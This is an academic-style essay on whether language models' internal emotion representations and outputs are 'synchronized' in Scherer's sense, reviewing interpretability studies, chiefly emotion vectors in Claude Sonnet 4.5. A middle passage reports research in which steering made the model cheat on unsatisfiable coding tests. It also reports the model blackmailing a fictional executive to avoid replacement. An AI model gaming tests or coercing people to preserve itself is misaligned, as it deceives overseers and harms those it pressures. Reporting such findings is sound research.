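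Premise 2 covers any feedforward network that matches the behaviour, not just an unrolled one, including shortcuts with no counterpart to the loop's intermediate steps. Supporters of integrated information theory largely accept it. *Consciousness* (2014) grants that a feedforward network can approximate what any looped one does within a limited number of steps, though it usually needs many more units. *From the Phenomenology to the Mechanisms of Consciousness* calls such networks "zombie" systems because nothing inside them causes what happens in the input layer, and the output layer has no effect on anything inside them.

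Usher, Negro and colleagues (2023), in *When philosophical nuance matters*, reply that the argument would also make theories about how people think unscientific. If behaviour is the only admissible evidence, nobody can distinguish a thinking person from Blockhead, a robot imagined by the philosopher Ned Block that behaves like a person by looking up every response in an enormous table. Since psychologists have made progress on how people think, Usher and colleagues conclude that something must be wrong with the argument. They think researchers may use brain measurements and their own experience as evidence. For example, researchers could disrupt the returning signals in their own brains with magnetic pulses and notice whether their experience changes.

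Usher and colleagues accept that such tests would support conclusions only about humans. They also quote Herzog, Schurger and Doerig (2022), *First-person experience cannot rescue causal structure theories from the unfolding argument*, which had already defended the argument against a similar objection. The quoted reply concerns global workspace theory, which ties consciousness to making information available throughout the brain. Herzog and colleagues say that if the workspace is defined by its function, a lookup table also realizes a workspace. Usher and colleagues answer that the table and the workspace then have only their behaviour in common.

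*A Disproof of Large Language Model Consciousness* (Hoel, 2025) extends the argument to any replacement that behaves the same way, such as a lookup table or the shortest program that computes the same answers. Hoel also calls a theory trivial if it predicts consciousness from behaviour alone, because it can't fail a test that uses behaviour as its evidence. He cites O'Reilly-Shah and colleagues, who showed that a fixed feedforward network can't replace every recurrent network that keeps learning. This result limits the second premise for brains, but not for a language model whose weights no longer change.

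The dilemma doesn't apply to synchronization. It depends on the fourth premise, that researchers need some sign of consciousness before they can interpret what they find inside a system. They need no such sign to identify synchronization, because Scherer defines it as a relation between components, which they can look for directly. The third premise also allows measurements of a system's internal workings, and researchers can measure those in full in a language model.

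The distinction between behaviour and mechanism does transfer. Usher and colleagues describe a system at three levels: its behaviour, the procedure that produces the behaviour, and the physical structure that carries out the procedure. The six-layer stack and the loop behave alike and follow the same procedure, but have different structures. The shortcut shares only their behaviour. The claim that appraisal and expression influence each other is about the procedure, so it can be true of the stack but not of the shortcut. Doerig and colleagues also use the procedural level when they sketch a global workspace without loops, in which each layer copies its contents to the next and other parts of the network can read them at any depth. A residual stream does something close to this.

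He and colleagues measured how much recording a network's internal activity helps to distinguish it from another network. They compared a looped network of four units with a feedforward chain, built so that both responded to every input with the same probabilities when the output was read after a set delay. The looped network had a φ of 0.28 bits and the chain had none, yet no number of trials that only set the input and read the output could distinguish them. When the experimenters also recorded one interior unit, about 17 trials were enough to reach odds of 20 to 1.

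## Whether internal emotion representations and outputs agree in language models

A transformer's design lets an appraisal-like representation affect the output but doesn't guarantee that it will. How closely the two agree depends on what the network has learned, so researchers have to measure it. Whether a measurement is relevant to synchronization depends partly on whose emotion the model represents. A model that receives a furious customer's complaint will probably represent anger, but the anger is the customer's, and a good reply won't sound angry. It also matters whether the researchers only read the representation or also changed it.

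### The 171 emotion vectors

The most detailed evidence comes from Sofroniew and colleagues' work on Claude Sonnet 4.5. They listed 171 emotion words, from "afraid" to "worthless", and for each word had the model write 12 short stories on each of 100 topics. Their instructions banned the word and its synonyms, so the stories had to convey the emotion through behaviour, bodily sensations and circumstances. They then derived a direction from each word's stories, which they call an emotion vector. Without the ban, these vectors might have tracked little more than the words.

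They then tested the vectors on messages that suggest an emotion without naming it. In one, someone is breaking into the user's flat and the user's phone is almost dead. The readings were generally high for the emotion each message was meant to suggest.

The vectors are also arranged much as people arrange emotions. Their main axis runs from unpleasant to pleasant and accounts for 26% of the variation. For the 45 emotions that also appear in a study of human ratings, position on this axis had a correlation of 0.81 with how pleasant people rated each emotion. A second axis roughly matches how agitated or calm an emotion is, with a correlation of 0.66.

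Claude isn't the only model with this arrangement. *Where Do Models Find Happiness?* (2026) reports the same pleasantness axis in two small open models, Apertus-8B and Gemma-4-E4B, with correlations of up to 0.76 and 0.83. *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model* (2026) examines the question in a base model, which has not had the further training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. Sofroniew and colleagues aren't surprised by the arrangement, because they expect even a simple model of word meanings to produce something similar. A map of emotions shows that a model has learned how the concepts relate, but not whether its fear reading and its reply agree in a particular conversation.

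*Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?* (2026) objects that having one consistent pattern per emotion is unlike the human brain, where the neural signs of an emotion vary. This objection is more about whether the models' emotions resemble human ones than whether their internal representations and outputs agree.

### From the meaning of words to the coming reply

The same vector reading can mean different things at different layers. In one experiment, a user says their marriage has been either really hard or really good lately, then describes an anniversary party in identical words. In early layers, the "happy" readings for the two versions differed most at the word "hard" or "good" and hardly at all during the party description. In late layers, the difference persisted through the description and was large at the colon before the reply, where the model has to start either congratulating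 a happy couple or helping an unhappy one.

Negation produced a similar result. In early layers, an emotion word gave similar readings whether or not the user was feeling the emotion. By the late layers, the reading for the negated version had dropped to almost zero. Sofroniew and colleagues conclude that early layers mostly represent the emotional meaning of nearby words, while later layers combine that meaning with context to represent the emotion relevant to the upcoming text.

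An early-layer reading is a poor candidate for an appraisal because it reflects the emotional tone of the words, and a party sounds cheerful whatever state the marriage is in. Later-layer readings depend on what the words mean for the person, which is closer to what Scherer means by appraisal.

To see whether these readings carry over into the reply, the researchers used eight messages in which the user's emotion differs from the one a sensible reply would show. In one, the user has just put all their retirement savings into a cryptocurrency that a colleague recommended, and the model's reply begins "I'm concerned about this decision". The researchers took emotion readings at the punctuation near the end of the user's message, at the colon before the reply, and across the first 20 tokens of the reply. The readings at the colon correlated at 0.87 with those in the reply, compared with 0.59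 for the readings from the user's message.

Squaring the correlations shows that the readings at the colon account for about 76% of the variation in the reply's readings, while the user's readings account for about 35%. The pass that ends at the colon produces only the first word of the reply, so a representation formed there matches what the model writes over the next 20 passes.

But both sides of this comparison are vector readings, and nobody rated how concerned or cheerful the replies sounded. The same method applied to the father would compare his brain activity just before he speaks with his brain activity while he speaks, without recording his voice. The 0.87 figure therefore can't be compared with the human correlations between feeling and facial expression. The test also used only eight messages, and the "loving" reading rose at the colon in all of them, so some of the agreement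 may come from a caring tone that the model adopts with almost everyone.

It is also unclear whether the colon reading is an appraisal. Sofroniew and colleagues describe the later-layer representations partly as preparation for the response. If the "terrified" pattern in the painkiller case is a plan to sound alarmed, its agreement with the reply shows only that the reply followed the plan. In the father, the equivalent would be his throat tightening before he speaks, not his judgement that his daughter is in danger. The pattern changes with the dose, which suggests that it contains some assessment, but a plan based on an assessment would also change with the dose.

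### What probes and steering can show

Reading an emotion vector is a form of probing. A successful probe shows that a simple calculation can extract information from the activations, but not that the network uses that information.

In an experiment that illustrates the gap, researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to choose between pairs drawn from 64 activities, such as organizing folders or helping someone to commit fraud, and converted the choices into chess-style ratings. The model tended to prefer activities that more strongly raised the "blissful" reading, with a correlation of 0.71, while the correlation for "hostile" was −0.74. Both correlations were much the same in every layer the researchers examined.

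They then steered with these vectors while the model processed half of the activities. Adding the "blissful" vector raised the ratings of those activities by an average of 212 points, and adding the "hostile" vector lowered them by 303. Unsteered ratings ranged from 521 to 2,885. Steering had a strong effect only in the middle layers. In the other layers, the readings predicted the model's choices about as well, but changing them had little effect, so the readings alone could not show which layers mattered.

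Steering shows what a direction can do when someone adds it, which may differ from what the network ordinarily does with it, as in the small network with weights u and v. Strong steering can also degrade the model's output. In the preference experiment, the added vector was half the usual length of the residual stream, and at that strength the model's descriptions of the activities began to lose their content.

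One steering experiment measured how adding an emotion vector affected the next word, which is all that a single pass produces. The researchers asked "How does he feel?" and started the answer with "He feels". The matching emotion word became more probable and the other emotion words less probable. With the "angry" vector added, the model went on to describe a man with clenched fists and bared teeth. When they asked "How do you feel?" and started the answer with "I feel", the matching word again became more probable, but with the "angry" vector added, the model wrote that it was functioning properly and ready to help.

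These results are compatible because a large relative increase can leave a word unlikely. If "angry" rose from 0.01% to 1%, it would be a hundred times more probable, but the model would still write something else 99% of the time. For a single pass, expression means a shift in probabilities, and in that narrow sense the output followed the representation, although a reader would have seen no anger in the answer. At the same steering strength, the vectors also changed what the model wrote about a stranger more reliably than what it wrote about itself.

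### Desperation that leaves no trace

The clearest disagreement between a representation and visible emotion comes from tests of cheating. The model had to write programs for seven tasks whose requirements it could not meet honestly. In one, it had to add up lists of numbers faster than the programming language allows. The numbers in the test lists happened to be evenly spaced, so a program could pass with a formula that gives wrong totals for other lists.

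Without steering, the model cheated on this task 30% of the time. When the researchers added a small amount of the "desperate" vector, one-twentieth of the stream's usual length, it cheated every time, and when they subtracted the same amount, it never did. Across all seven tasks, the cheating rate rose from about 5% with "desperate" strongly subtracted to about 70% with it strongly added. The "calm" vector had the opposite effect, with a cheating rate of about 65% when subtracted and near 10% when added.

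Sofroniew and colleagues give an example of a model that cheats methodically when steered toward desperation. It identifies the last test as too slow, finds a pattern in the test lists, and writes a program that checks only ten numbers before applying a formula. The researchers saw no clear sign of desperation or any other emotion in its reasoning. When they subtracted "calm" instead, the model cheated just as often on this task, but the transcript contains "WAIT. WAIT WAIT WAIT", an explicit question about whether it is supposed to cheat, and a celebration at the end. These emotional signs became more common as the steering grew stronger.

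Adding the "desperate" vector changed what the model did but not how it sounded, so the representation can affect something like an action tendency without changing expression. The father could react like the quiet cheater if he kept his voice level while running for his keys. The vector directly raises the scores of words such as "urgent" and "desperate", but at this strength that evidently didn't change the wording, so it probably affected cheating through the processing in later layers.

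This is the kind of independence that the driven reading requires, though one example transcript can't show how often it occurs. The researchers also added the desperation artificially. In ordinary use, whatever raises the "desperate" reading would also change other parts of the activations, and some of those changes might affect the wording. In an unsteered transcript of the same task, the reading rose as attempts failed and fell after the cheating solution passed. The model mildly complained during the task that the time limit was extremely strict.

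Adding the "desperate" vector came with no visible desperation in the cheating example, but it did in another test. The model played an AI at a fictional company that was about to replace it, and it had learned that the executive in charge was having an affair. An early version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 blackmailed him in 22% of runs. With "desperate" added at the same strength as in the cheating example, the rate was 72%, and the model's private notes became frantic and included a claim that threatening him was its "only chance to survive".

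### Hidden emotions

Sofroniew and colleagues also looked for emotions that a speaker has but doesn't show. They generated dialogues in which an introduction describes a character's real emotion and the character then displays a different one. In one dialogue, a character has been passed over for promotion a third time and is privately desperate about medical bills, but calmly tells a colleague that the person promoted is a good fit. The researchers used 15 emotions, which give 210 pairs of real and displayed emotion, and extracted a vector for each real emotion.

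The vector for hidden anger had high readings where people said things like "I am not angry" in situations that would normally make someone angry. It represented what the researchers call deflected emotion, rather than hidden feeling. When they added the deflected-fear vector for a character who owed 30,000 dollars to someone threatening to kill him, the character said he wasn't afraid of anything. When they subtracted the ordinary "afraid" vector instead, he explained his problem without denying any fear.

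The pattern was the same when users called the model useless or stupid. It answered calmly, its ordinary "angry" reading stayed low, and its deflected-anger reading was high. These readings don't establish that the model was hiding anger. If the vector represented hidden anger, adding it should have made blackmail more common, but it had little or no effect. The researchers also can't explain why the vectors gave high readings for some warm praise.

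Deflection is therefore weaker evidence of disagreement than it appears. A low "angry" reading agrees with a calm reply, and so does the deflection vector, since it represents the kind of reply the model is giving. The vector also carries some information about the emotion that the reply leaves out. About 80% of each deflection vector remained after the researchers removed everything it shared with the ordinary emotion vectors, and the remainder still favoured words for the unexpressed emotion.

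The researchers also checked whether any probe could read a character's emotion at every token, whatever the character was saying. They trained one classifier on a mixture of five conditions and tested it on held-out dialogues. Random guessing among the 15 emotions would be right 6.7% of the time.

| What the character does | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Shows the emotion | 71.3% |
| Hides it behind another emotion | 76.0% |
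| Talks about a neutral topic | 38.6% |
| Writes a story with a different emotion | 76.0% |
| Discusses someone else's emotion | 82.6% |

Sofroniew and colleagues hesitate to treat these figures as evidence of a steady inner state. When they ran the probe on a large collection of ordinary documents, it gave very low readings, and even the passages with the highest readings had little recognizable emotional content. They suspect that the probe had learned quirks of the generated dialogues. It was also slightly less accurate when characters showed their emotions than when they hid them, which fits that suspicion. Each introduction also stated the real emotion, and attention lets later tokens draw on earlier text, so a probe could do well by picking up traces of that statement.

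The researchers found no persistent emotional state that they trust. If Claude Sonnet 4.5 sounds consistently concerned throughout a conversation, it may be because it repeatedly arrives at a similar reading, perhaps by retrieving the reason for concern each time. The evidence that internal representations and outputs agree therefore concerns separate moments, not one state that the model carries through the reply.

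### Whose emotion the model represents

The emotion vectors respond to the emotions of any character, including the user and people in stories, and to emotions suited to the model's own reply. To learn how the model distinguishes speakers, Sofroniew and colleagues generated dialogues in which each speaker had a randomly chosen emotion. They found two nearly unrelated sets of directions, one for the current speaker's emotion and one for the other speaker's. Neither set is specific to the user or the assistant, and both reappeared when the researchers replaced those labels with "Person 1" and "Person 2".

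After the greeting "Hi, Claude", steering with the current speaker's "afraid" direction made the model plead for help, while steering with the direction for a frightened conversation partner made it say "You're safe". Some representations of the other person's emotion also resemble representations of a reaction to it. For example, the direction for an angry partner is closest to the current speaker's "sorry" and "guilty" directions, though the similarities are only 0.36 and 0.34, where 1 means the same direction.

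For synchronization, the relevant representation is that of the current speaker's emotion when the model begins its reply. The representation of the other speaker's emotion is closer to recognizing someone else's fear than to being afraid. It can still shape the reply, as a father's recognition of his daughter's fear would shape what he says to her.

Bollepally, Yamauchi and West (2026), in *From Encoding to Generation*, examined how much of the user's emotion reappears in replies from Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small open model with 28 layers. A probe at layer 11 was 63.6% accurate at identifying which of ten emotions a person's description of an event expressed, compared with 10% for guessing. A classifier that used only word frequencies reached 54.6%, so much of the information may lie in the choice of words.

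The researchers then had the model, in the role of a medical assistant, answer 200 messages in one or two sentences. They measured how closely each message and each reply aligned with the direction for the user's emotion. The average alignment was 0.239 for the messages and 0.125 for the replies, and the reply aligned less than the message in 77% of cases. The largest drops were for "furious" and "angry", while for "grateful" the alignment rose slightly. None of the replies to devastated users was closest to "devastated" among the ten emotions.

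The model encoded the user's emotion but often didn't keep it in the reply. A good reply often requires this loss of similarity to the user, since someone furious about a dent in their car needs help more than shared anger. The measure can't show whether the reply matched the model's own assessment of the event. It also comes from running the message and the reply through the model separately, so it compares the model's representations of two texts and doesn't trace one into the other. Bollepally and colleagues found that words related to the emotion received 1.89 times as much attention per token as the rest of the user's message while the model wrote. They treat this as a sign of where processing is concentrated, and say that only interventions could show whether it shapes the reply.

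### Expression on demand

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs "Feel"?*, studied how the same small Llama model expresses emotion itself. They wrote 480 short descriptions of events with good, neutral and bad outcomes, avoiding emotional words. They told the model to respond to each event six times, once each with anger, sadness, happiness, fear, surprise and disgust. For each event, they subtracted the average of the six versions from each one, leaving only what distinguished one emotion from another.

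From layer 9 the activations separated into clusters by emotion, and by layer 12 anger was near disgust and sadness near fear. The researchers then removed the instruction and added an emotion's direction to the activations in layers 11 to 20. On new events, the model expressed the chosen emotion 91.22% of the time, according to another language model whose judgements the researchers checked by hand.

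They also traced the directions to particular neurons and attention heads. Switching off the two to four most important neurons in each layer sharply reduced the network's internal emotion reading, and switching off as many as 128 reduced it little more. A few attention heads mattered in the same way. This test did not measure the tone of the text. When the researchers combined the neurons and heads into a circuit for each emotion and adjusted each circuit directly, the text expressed the chosen emotion in 99.65% of cases.

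The experiments show that the model can express six different emotions about the same event, and a driven link requires that expression can vary in this way. But the method leaves out appraisal, because whatever the model had worked out about an event was common to all six versions, so the subtraction would have removed it. The directions represent a tone that someone chose from outside, which is closer to Scherer's pull effects on expression than to a push from appraisal. Wang and colleagues didn't measure whether the model still represented a bad event as bad while describing it happily.

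### Changing the appraisal

*Mechanistic Interpretability of Emotion Inference in Large Language Models* (Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues, 2025) studied appraisal in close to the strict sense. It used 6,800 short accounts that people wrote about events in their own lives. Each writer had named the emotion they felt and rated 23 appraisals, including how pleasant the event was and whether they or someone else had caused it. The researchers prompted ten open language models to give the writer's emotion as the next word, so each answer came from a single forward pass.

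In the smallest model, the 16-layer Llama 3.2 1B, a probe for the writer's emotion improved up to layer 10 and hardly at all afterwards. To check whether this information affected the answer, the researchers copied activations from the pass for one account into the pass for another. Copying them in early layers had no effect, but copying them from about layer 10 onward usually changed the answer to the first account's emotion. In the other nine models, the emotion also became fixed around the middle of the network.

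Probes for the appraisals found little in the early layers and strong signals in the later ones. The researchers then steered the small model along individual appraisal directions, after removing what each shared with the others. At layer 9, strengthening the appraisal that someone else had caused the event produced more answers of "anger", and weakening it produced more of "guilt". Strengthening pleasantness produced more "joy" and "pride", and weakening it produced more "sadness", "guilt" and "anger". Appraisal theory predicts all of these shifts. The paper is inconsistent about the effect of making an event seem both pleasant and caused by someone else. Its main text reports more "pride", while a chart caption reports more "joy".

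Steering in the last layers had no effect, so here too the answer had stopped depending on a representation that was easy to read. Wang and colleagues explain this with their finding that appraisal and emotion directions are related in early layers but almost unrelated by the end. Steering in the earliest layers gave results that made no psychological sense, perhaps because later layers overwrote the changes. They take the uneven effects across layers as a sign that emotion arises from many layers together and not from one stage.

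Tak and colleagues say that the appraisals may only be correlated with the emotions, or that the emotions may influence the appraisals. For example, a pleasantness direction could contain some of the model's representation of joy, so that adding it would partly add joy. They also analysed only accounts on which the model and the writer agreed, and tested appraisal steering only on the smallest model.

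In these experiments, a model that answers "guilt" is labelling the emotion of the person who wrote the account, not expressing guilt. It is like a friend who hears the father's story, learns that he had left the bottle on the kitchen table, and changes their description of him from "frightened" to "guilty". To test the driven reading directly, researchers could apply Tak and colleagues' method to the model's own reply. They would change an appraisal in the painkiller case, such as whether anyone can still reverse the harm, and measure how the probabilities for the first word of the reply shift.

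## Whether a built-in link meets the criterion or empties it

Emotion representations influence what language models write, but the link is imperfect. If it were perfect, every alarming message would raise the appraisal-like representation, and every rise would make the reply sound more worried. Someone who thinks this counts as emotional synchronization could call it the closest synchronization anyone has observed. A critic could answer that engineers had connected two parts of a machine, and that calling the connection "synchronization" adds nothing.

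No one seems to have published an argument on exactly this question. The psychologists Amit Goldenberg and James Gross come closest in *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?*, but they ask whether a model has functional emotions, not whether a built-in link can count as synchronization. The arguments on both sides therefore draw on texts written for other purposes, whose writers might reject some of the inferences.

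### A condition satisfied by design

Scherer's definition covers what has to change, in what manner, and in response to what kind of event, but not how the organism came to be coordinated. On this wording, evolution, learning or an engineer could have arranged the coordination, and coordination that was designed in would still count.

A condition that some things are guaranteed to meet isn't empty if it excludes others. Every multiple of four is even, for example, but being even still excludes 7. Likewise, the synchronization criterion could be certain to hold for one kind of network and still exclude a gloomy mood or a liking for coffee.

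Scherer's reason for including synchronization also favours the defender. An important event disrupts whatever the organism was doing, so most of its subsystems have to help prepare a response that fits the appraisal. Scherer calls the coordination of this large mobilization "response synchronization". If this is the point of synchronization, what matters is that the parts of the response suit the event. A network that follows an assessment of danger with a warning achieves some of this, wherever the link came from.

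But some descriptions depend on how a thing came about. Walsh (2023), in *Emotions as emergent properties*, describes a grid of black and white cells that change according to simple rules until they form a bow-tie. The shape is emergent because it arises from the system's own activity. The same shape printed with a carved stamp would not be emergent. Scherer also calls emotions emergent, so a critic could say that, like the stamped bow-tie, agreement between appraisal and expression is not emergent if a designer builds it in.

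This objection works against some machines, but it fits a trained network poorly. Engineers choose a language model's architecture and training procedure, but they don't write the weights that make its reply to an overdose sound worried. Walsh contrasts a car engine, whose designers decide its function, with human emotion, which develops differently in each person. When cut off in traffic, one driver is mildly annoyed, another is enraged, and a third is unbothered. Language models fall somewhere between the engine and human emotion. Training can give similar models different internal mechanisms, as He and colleagues found, but a finished model's weights stop changing, whereas people keep learning.

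The phrase "built-in link" can therefore mean either the channel between representation and output, which engineers build, or the agreement between the two, which only training can produce. *Exploring Synchrony for Communication in Modular Neural Networks* (2026) describes a network in which a similar distinction applies to synchronization in nearly the physicists' sense. The network answers questions about images, and its modules each hold some content and a phase. They write to and read from one shared channel, and the closer their phases, the more strongly they communicate. Both the contents and the phases change over a set number of internal steps. The designers settled how modules influence one another, but the computation determines which ones align. The artificial coupling is no reason to deny that the modules synchronize.

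Much of human emotion is automatic and runs one way, so a critic who objects to these features in a network's link would have to object to them in people too. Scherer's 2010 chapter concludes that when a person evaluates events realistically, "appropriate response preparation should normally follow automatically". If a reliable link disqualified a system, this person would count as less synchronized than someone whose reactions regularly don't fit their evaluations.

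Parts of the human link are fixed in a stronger sense. Grandjean and colleagues distinguish three levels of appraisal. At the lowest, the sensory-motor level, genes largely determine the checks, which compare an event with stored templates. The paper also describes a nerve pathway in rats that runs directly from a relay station for sounds to the amygdala, a structure that helps process emotion. The amygdala then triggers rudimentary bodily and behavioural responses, according to the neuroscientist Joseph LeDoux, and the rat doesn't have to form this connection anew each time something frightens it.

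However, researchers hesitate to speak of emotion where the human link is most fixed. Scherer places the startle response at the lowest level of his scheme, among the changes that a single appraisal produces, and says it may form part of an emotion such as surprise or fear. Goldenberg and Gross describe emotion as "more sustained than a reflex". The same nerves can also carry different signals. The facial muscles that produce a frightened expression also bite, squint and form sounds, as Walsh points out, and the nervous arousal that occurs in fear also regulates breathing and digestion. So the human case shows that synchronization can run through fixed connections, but not that permanent agreement would count as synchronization.

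### The smiley classifier

A simple program shows why the critic is worried. It reads a message and computes a danger score between 0 and 1. If the score is above 0.5, it prints "danger" and a frightened smiley. Otherwise it prints "safe" and a cheerful smiley. It would print the frightened smiley for the message about 8,000 mg of painkillers and the cheerful one for the message about 1,000 mg.

The classifier meets the criterion on the co-occurrence reading, because it evaluates an event and its label and smiley change together in response. Their correlation is 1, whereas the highest average correlation between feeling and expression in the film studies was 0.74. Scherer can't have meant a criterion that ranks this program above every group of people in those studies.

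*Theoretical approaches to the study of emotion in humans and machines* opens with an early machine of this kind, an eighteenth-century android built by the Swiss watchmakers Pierre and Henri-Louis Jacquet-Droz. It played the harmonium, breathing and moving its head, eyes and lips in time with the emotion in the music. It had more of the outward components than the classifier does, but it didn't evaluate the music, so it fails the part of the definition that requires a response to an evaluation. The classifier is the harder case because it does contain an evaluation, though a crude one.

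Scherer would not credit the classifier with emotion. He does not credit his own service robot with it, and he places emoticons at the extreme end of the pull effects. He argues that modeling a rival theory, the theory of basic emotions, would require building in a ready-made reaction for each of a large number of events, which would make the model "circular and trivial". He is criticizing a theory of emotion, not his own criterion, but the objection applies here too. If a programmer has written the match between label and smiley into the code, we learn nothing new by finding it later.

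The defender can reply that other clauses in the definition exclude the classifier. An overdose doesn't bear on any major concern of the program, because nothing goes better or worse for it. The program has at most two of the five components, and it doesn't go through an episode. Scherer himself relies on combinations of features. He rates everyday emotions and six other kinds of affective state on eight features, and none of the six differs from everyday emotions in synchronization alone. Interpersonal stances, such as being polite, cold or supportive towards someone, rate low on synchronization, but they also depend less on appraisal, are less intense and last longer. Of the kinds he lists, a stance may also best describe the warm tone that a chat assistant adopts with almost everyone, since he allows that people use stances strategically.

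This reply shows that the classifier has no emotion, which the critic never disputed, but it doesn't show whether the label and the smiley are synchronized. Engineers could also remove the other obstacles one at a time. They could put the program in a small robot with a battery it has to keep charged, a fan, wheels, a display and a sensor that monitors all of them, and let one danger score control everything. The robot would then have something like a major concern and a rough counterpart of each component, and its reaction to an approaching flood would start and stop. The other clauses would exclude much less, so the decision would depend on the synchronization clause. On the co-occurrence reading, the robot would satisfy that clause perfectly.

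The driven reading gives a different answer because it requires that the components could vary separately. The robot's fan, wheels and display can't, since the score alone determines what each does. The answer therefore depends mostly on this requirement, which needs a precise definition.

### One variable under two names

The classifier's label and smiley both show whether the score is above 0.5, so they are one variable in two notations, like a temperature in Celsius and in Fahrenheit. Their agreement needs no coordination and is therefore not synchronization.

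Researchers could make the same mistake with a language model. If they found a "fear" direction by searching for whatever most raised the probability of fearful words, its agreement with fearful words would be a product of the search. Sofroniew and colleagues avoided the most obvious form of this problem by deriving their directions from stories. Some overlap remains, because adding the "afraid" direction directly raises the scores of words such as "panic". If the network includes the fear reading in the sum that produces the score for "panic", the score will rise with the reading because the reading is part of it.

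How much the built-in link matters depends on the layer where fear is measured. Measuring it after the last layer is close to measuring the output itself, but two-thirds of the way through the network, many layers remain before the output. The representation and the output are distinct to the extent that the processing between them could have produced a different result.

The best evidence that appraisal and expression are two things comes from cases in which one changes without the other. With the "desperate" vector added, Claude Sonnet 4.5 cheated at its programming task without sounding desperate. In the classifier, by contrast, any change to the danger score that alters the label also alters the smiley.

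A subtler kind of double counting is harder to rule out. The "terrified" pattern may already be a plan to sound worried, in which case researchers would be comparing two stages of expression. To avoid this, they would have to identify the judgement that the dose is dangerous separately from the intention to sound alarmed. Tak and colleagues' appraisal directions, such as whether someone else caused the event, suit this better than emotion words do.

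### What it takes to vary apart

The effort people put into feigning emotions supports Scherer's claim that the subsystems work independently much of the time. His 2010 chapter covers cultural rules about which emotions to show, and fabrication, which is showing an emotion one doesn't have. Fabrication takes skill because face, voice and body have to agree for the performance to be convincing, and people find it hard to monitor so many cues at once. If appraisal and expression were one variable, nobody could feign an emotion, and no society would need rules about showing emotions.

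"Could vary apart" is too strict a test if it means that the components could differ while everything else stayed the same. A forward pass fails it, because the same text always produces the same activations and probabilities. But if brains are deterministic, people fail it too. An exact copy of the father, hearing the same news in the same state, would react as he did, and nobody would conclude from this that his face and his judgement were not synchronized.

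If the phrase instead means that someone could force the components apart, then every pair of things could vary apart. A programmer could rewrite the classifier to print a cheerful face next to "danger", just as someone could bend the minute hand of a clock.

A workable meaning lies between these. Two components can vary separately if something the system ordinarily encounters affects one of them without acting through the other, so that they sometimes don't match. The stairs affect the father's pulse without changing his judgement of the news, and his wish not to frighten his daughter can keep his voice level while he is still afraid for her. No message can produce a mismatch between the classifier's label and its smiley, because the same score alone determines both.

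A language model probably meets this standard. Users often specify a tone, a format or a character to play, and any of these can change the wording of a reply to the same event. Wang and colleagues had a small model describe each event in six emotional tones, but they didn't check whether its assessment of the event stayed the same across all six, so half of the evidence is still missing. An experimenter could test this by asking Claude to answer the overdose message in the style of a cheerful advertisement and comparing its internal assessment of the danger with the one it makes when answering normally.

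The components' ability to vary independently also matters because synchronization reduces that variation. Walsh proposes that during an emotional episode the components constrain one another and so have fewer degrees of freedom, or possible states. In Walsh's example, a student is painting in class while daydreaming about lunch and her marks when her neighbour accidentally elbows her. The pain raises her arousal, which leads her to read his ambiguous expression as hostile. Her thoughts narrow to his supposed wish to hurt her, which arouses her further. Her thoughts could range more widely while she was daydreaming than they can once she is angry.

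A numerical example shows how this separates a person from the classifier. Let appraisal and expression each be low, medium or high, which gives nine possible pairs. Suppose all nine are equally common in the father over an ordinary day, so that an observer can learn nothing about his appraisal from his face. During the phone call, only the three matching pairs occur, so an observer can read his appraisal from his face, and the information his face carries about it rises from 0 bits to as much as log₂ 3, or about 1.58 bits. A three-level version of the classifier would also show only the matching pairs, so its smiley would also carry up to 1.58 bits about its label. An observer who measured only alarming events would find no difference between them. At other times, the father's figure falls back to zero while the classifier's stays the same.

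The synchronization criterion therefore has content where agreement during an emotional reaction exceeds agreement outside it. The case against built-in links succeeds for the classifier, where agreement is always the same during a reaction as outside one. The comparison still has to be made for language models, using dull messages as well as alarming ones.

### Onset, cost and end

A critic can accept that the parts of a network vary separately and still object that a permanent connection isn't an event. Scherer describes synchronization and desynchronization "within the bounded episode", and in Walsh's interpretation of his model, an episode begins when synchronization rises above a threshold and ends when it falls below. A trained network's weights don't change when a message arrives, so it seems that its appraisal and expression can't become connected at one moment and disconnected at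 another.

That doesn't follow, because fixed weights can produce a link whose strength depends on the message. Let h be the appraisal, with +1 for bad news, and let n be the tone the user has asked for, with −1 for cheerful. Let r be how serious the matter is, from 0 to 1. A network could compute its expression as

$$o = r h + (1 - r)\, n$$

Suppose the user has asked for cheerful replies and mentions a coffee stain on a library book. If r, the weight of the appraisal, is 0.1, the output is 0.1 − 0.9 = −0.8, so the reply stays cheerful. If the user then mentions an overdose and r rises to 0.9, the output is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8, and the reply sounds worried. The formula is the same both times, and only the weight changes. Sander and colleagues suggest something similar for people, that appraisal increases the coupling between components.

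This gives a pass an onset in the sense that one message engages the link and another doesn't. But the coffee message and the overdose message go through separate passes, so this isn't an onset within one continuing system.

The case for requiring synchronization to use up resources is weaker. The drain on resources that Scherer describes is a consequence of synchronization in bodies with limited resources. A system that coordinated its parts without that drain would still have coordinated them.

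It is harder to identify an end to synchronization in a forward pass. A pass stops after its last layer, but stopping isn't the same as desynchronizing. When the father calms down, his heart responds to the stairs again and his face to the radio, so the components continue after their coordination ends. When a pass is over, no appraisal or expression remains that could vary independently, and the next pass computes new ones.

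Measurements in people can track the rise and fall of synchronization directly. In *Computational imaging during video game playing shows dynamic synchronization*, researchers calculated a synchronization index over time from players' behaviour and bodily signals. The index rose and fell with activity in sensory and motor regions, two deep structures (the caudate and the putamen), and the right posterior insula. These regions overlapped substantially with those identified by a separate index based on brain recordings alone. The results suggest that synchronization comes and goes during a game, but they can't show that the components influence one another, because the looped network used to calculate the behavioural index has that continual influence built in.

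### Reorganization across systems

For Goldenberg and Gross, emotions involve interpreting a situation and reorganizing how a person processes everything else. In fear, attention narrows to the threat, decisions speed up, memory favours emotional material and the body prepares to act. Goldenberg and Gross regard these shifts as part of the emotion, not its consequences.

They grant that Claude interprets situations to some extent, but they find no reorganization. They write that each forward pass is "computationally fixed in its structure", with no narrowing of attention, no acceleration of some pathways and no sustained shift in how the model weighs incoming information. In their view, an emotion representation influences the output in the same way as any other feature of the context.

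They don't object to the model's lack of a face, bodily arousal or conscious feeling, so adding components to it wouldn't answer their objection. The objection does bear on Scherer's synchronization criterion, though they don't discuss it, because a coordinated shift in attention, decisions and readiness to act is close to what he means by synchronized components.

The claim about fixed structure is true of the weights and of the order of the layers. It isn't true of how information moves through the network, because attention is computed afresh for each input. An attention head gives every token it can draw on a score and converts the scores into shares:

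$$\text{share of token } j = \frac{e^{\text{score}_j}}{\sum_k e^{\text{score}_k}}$$

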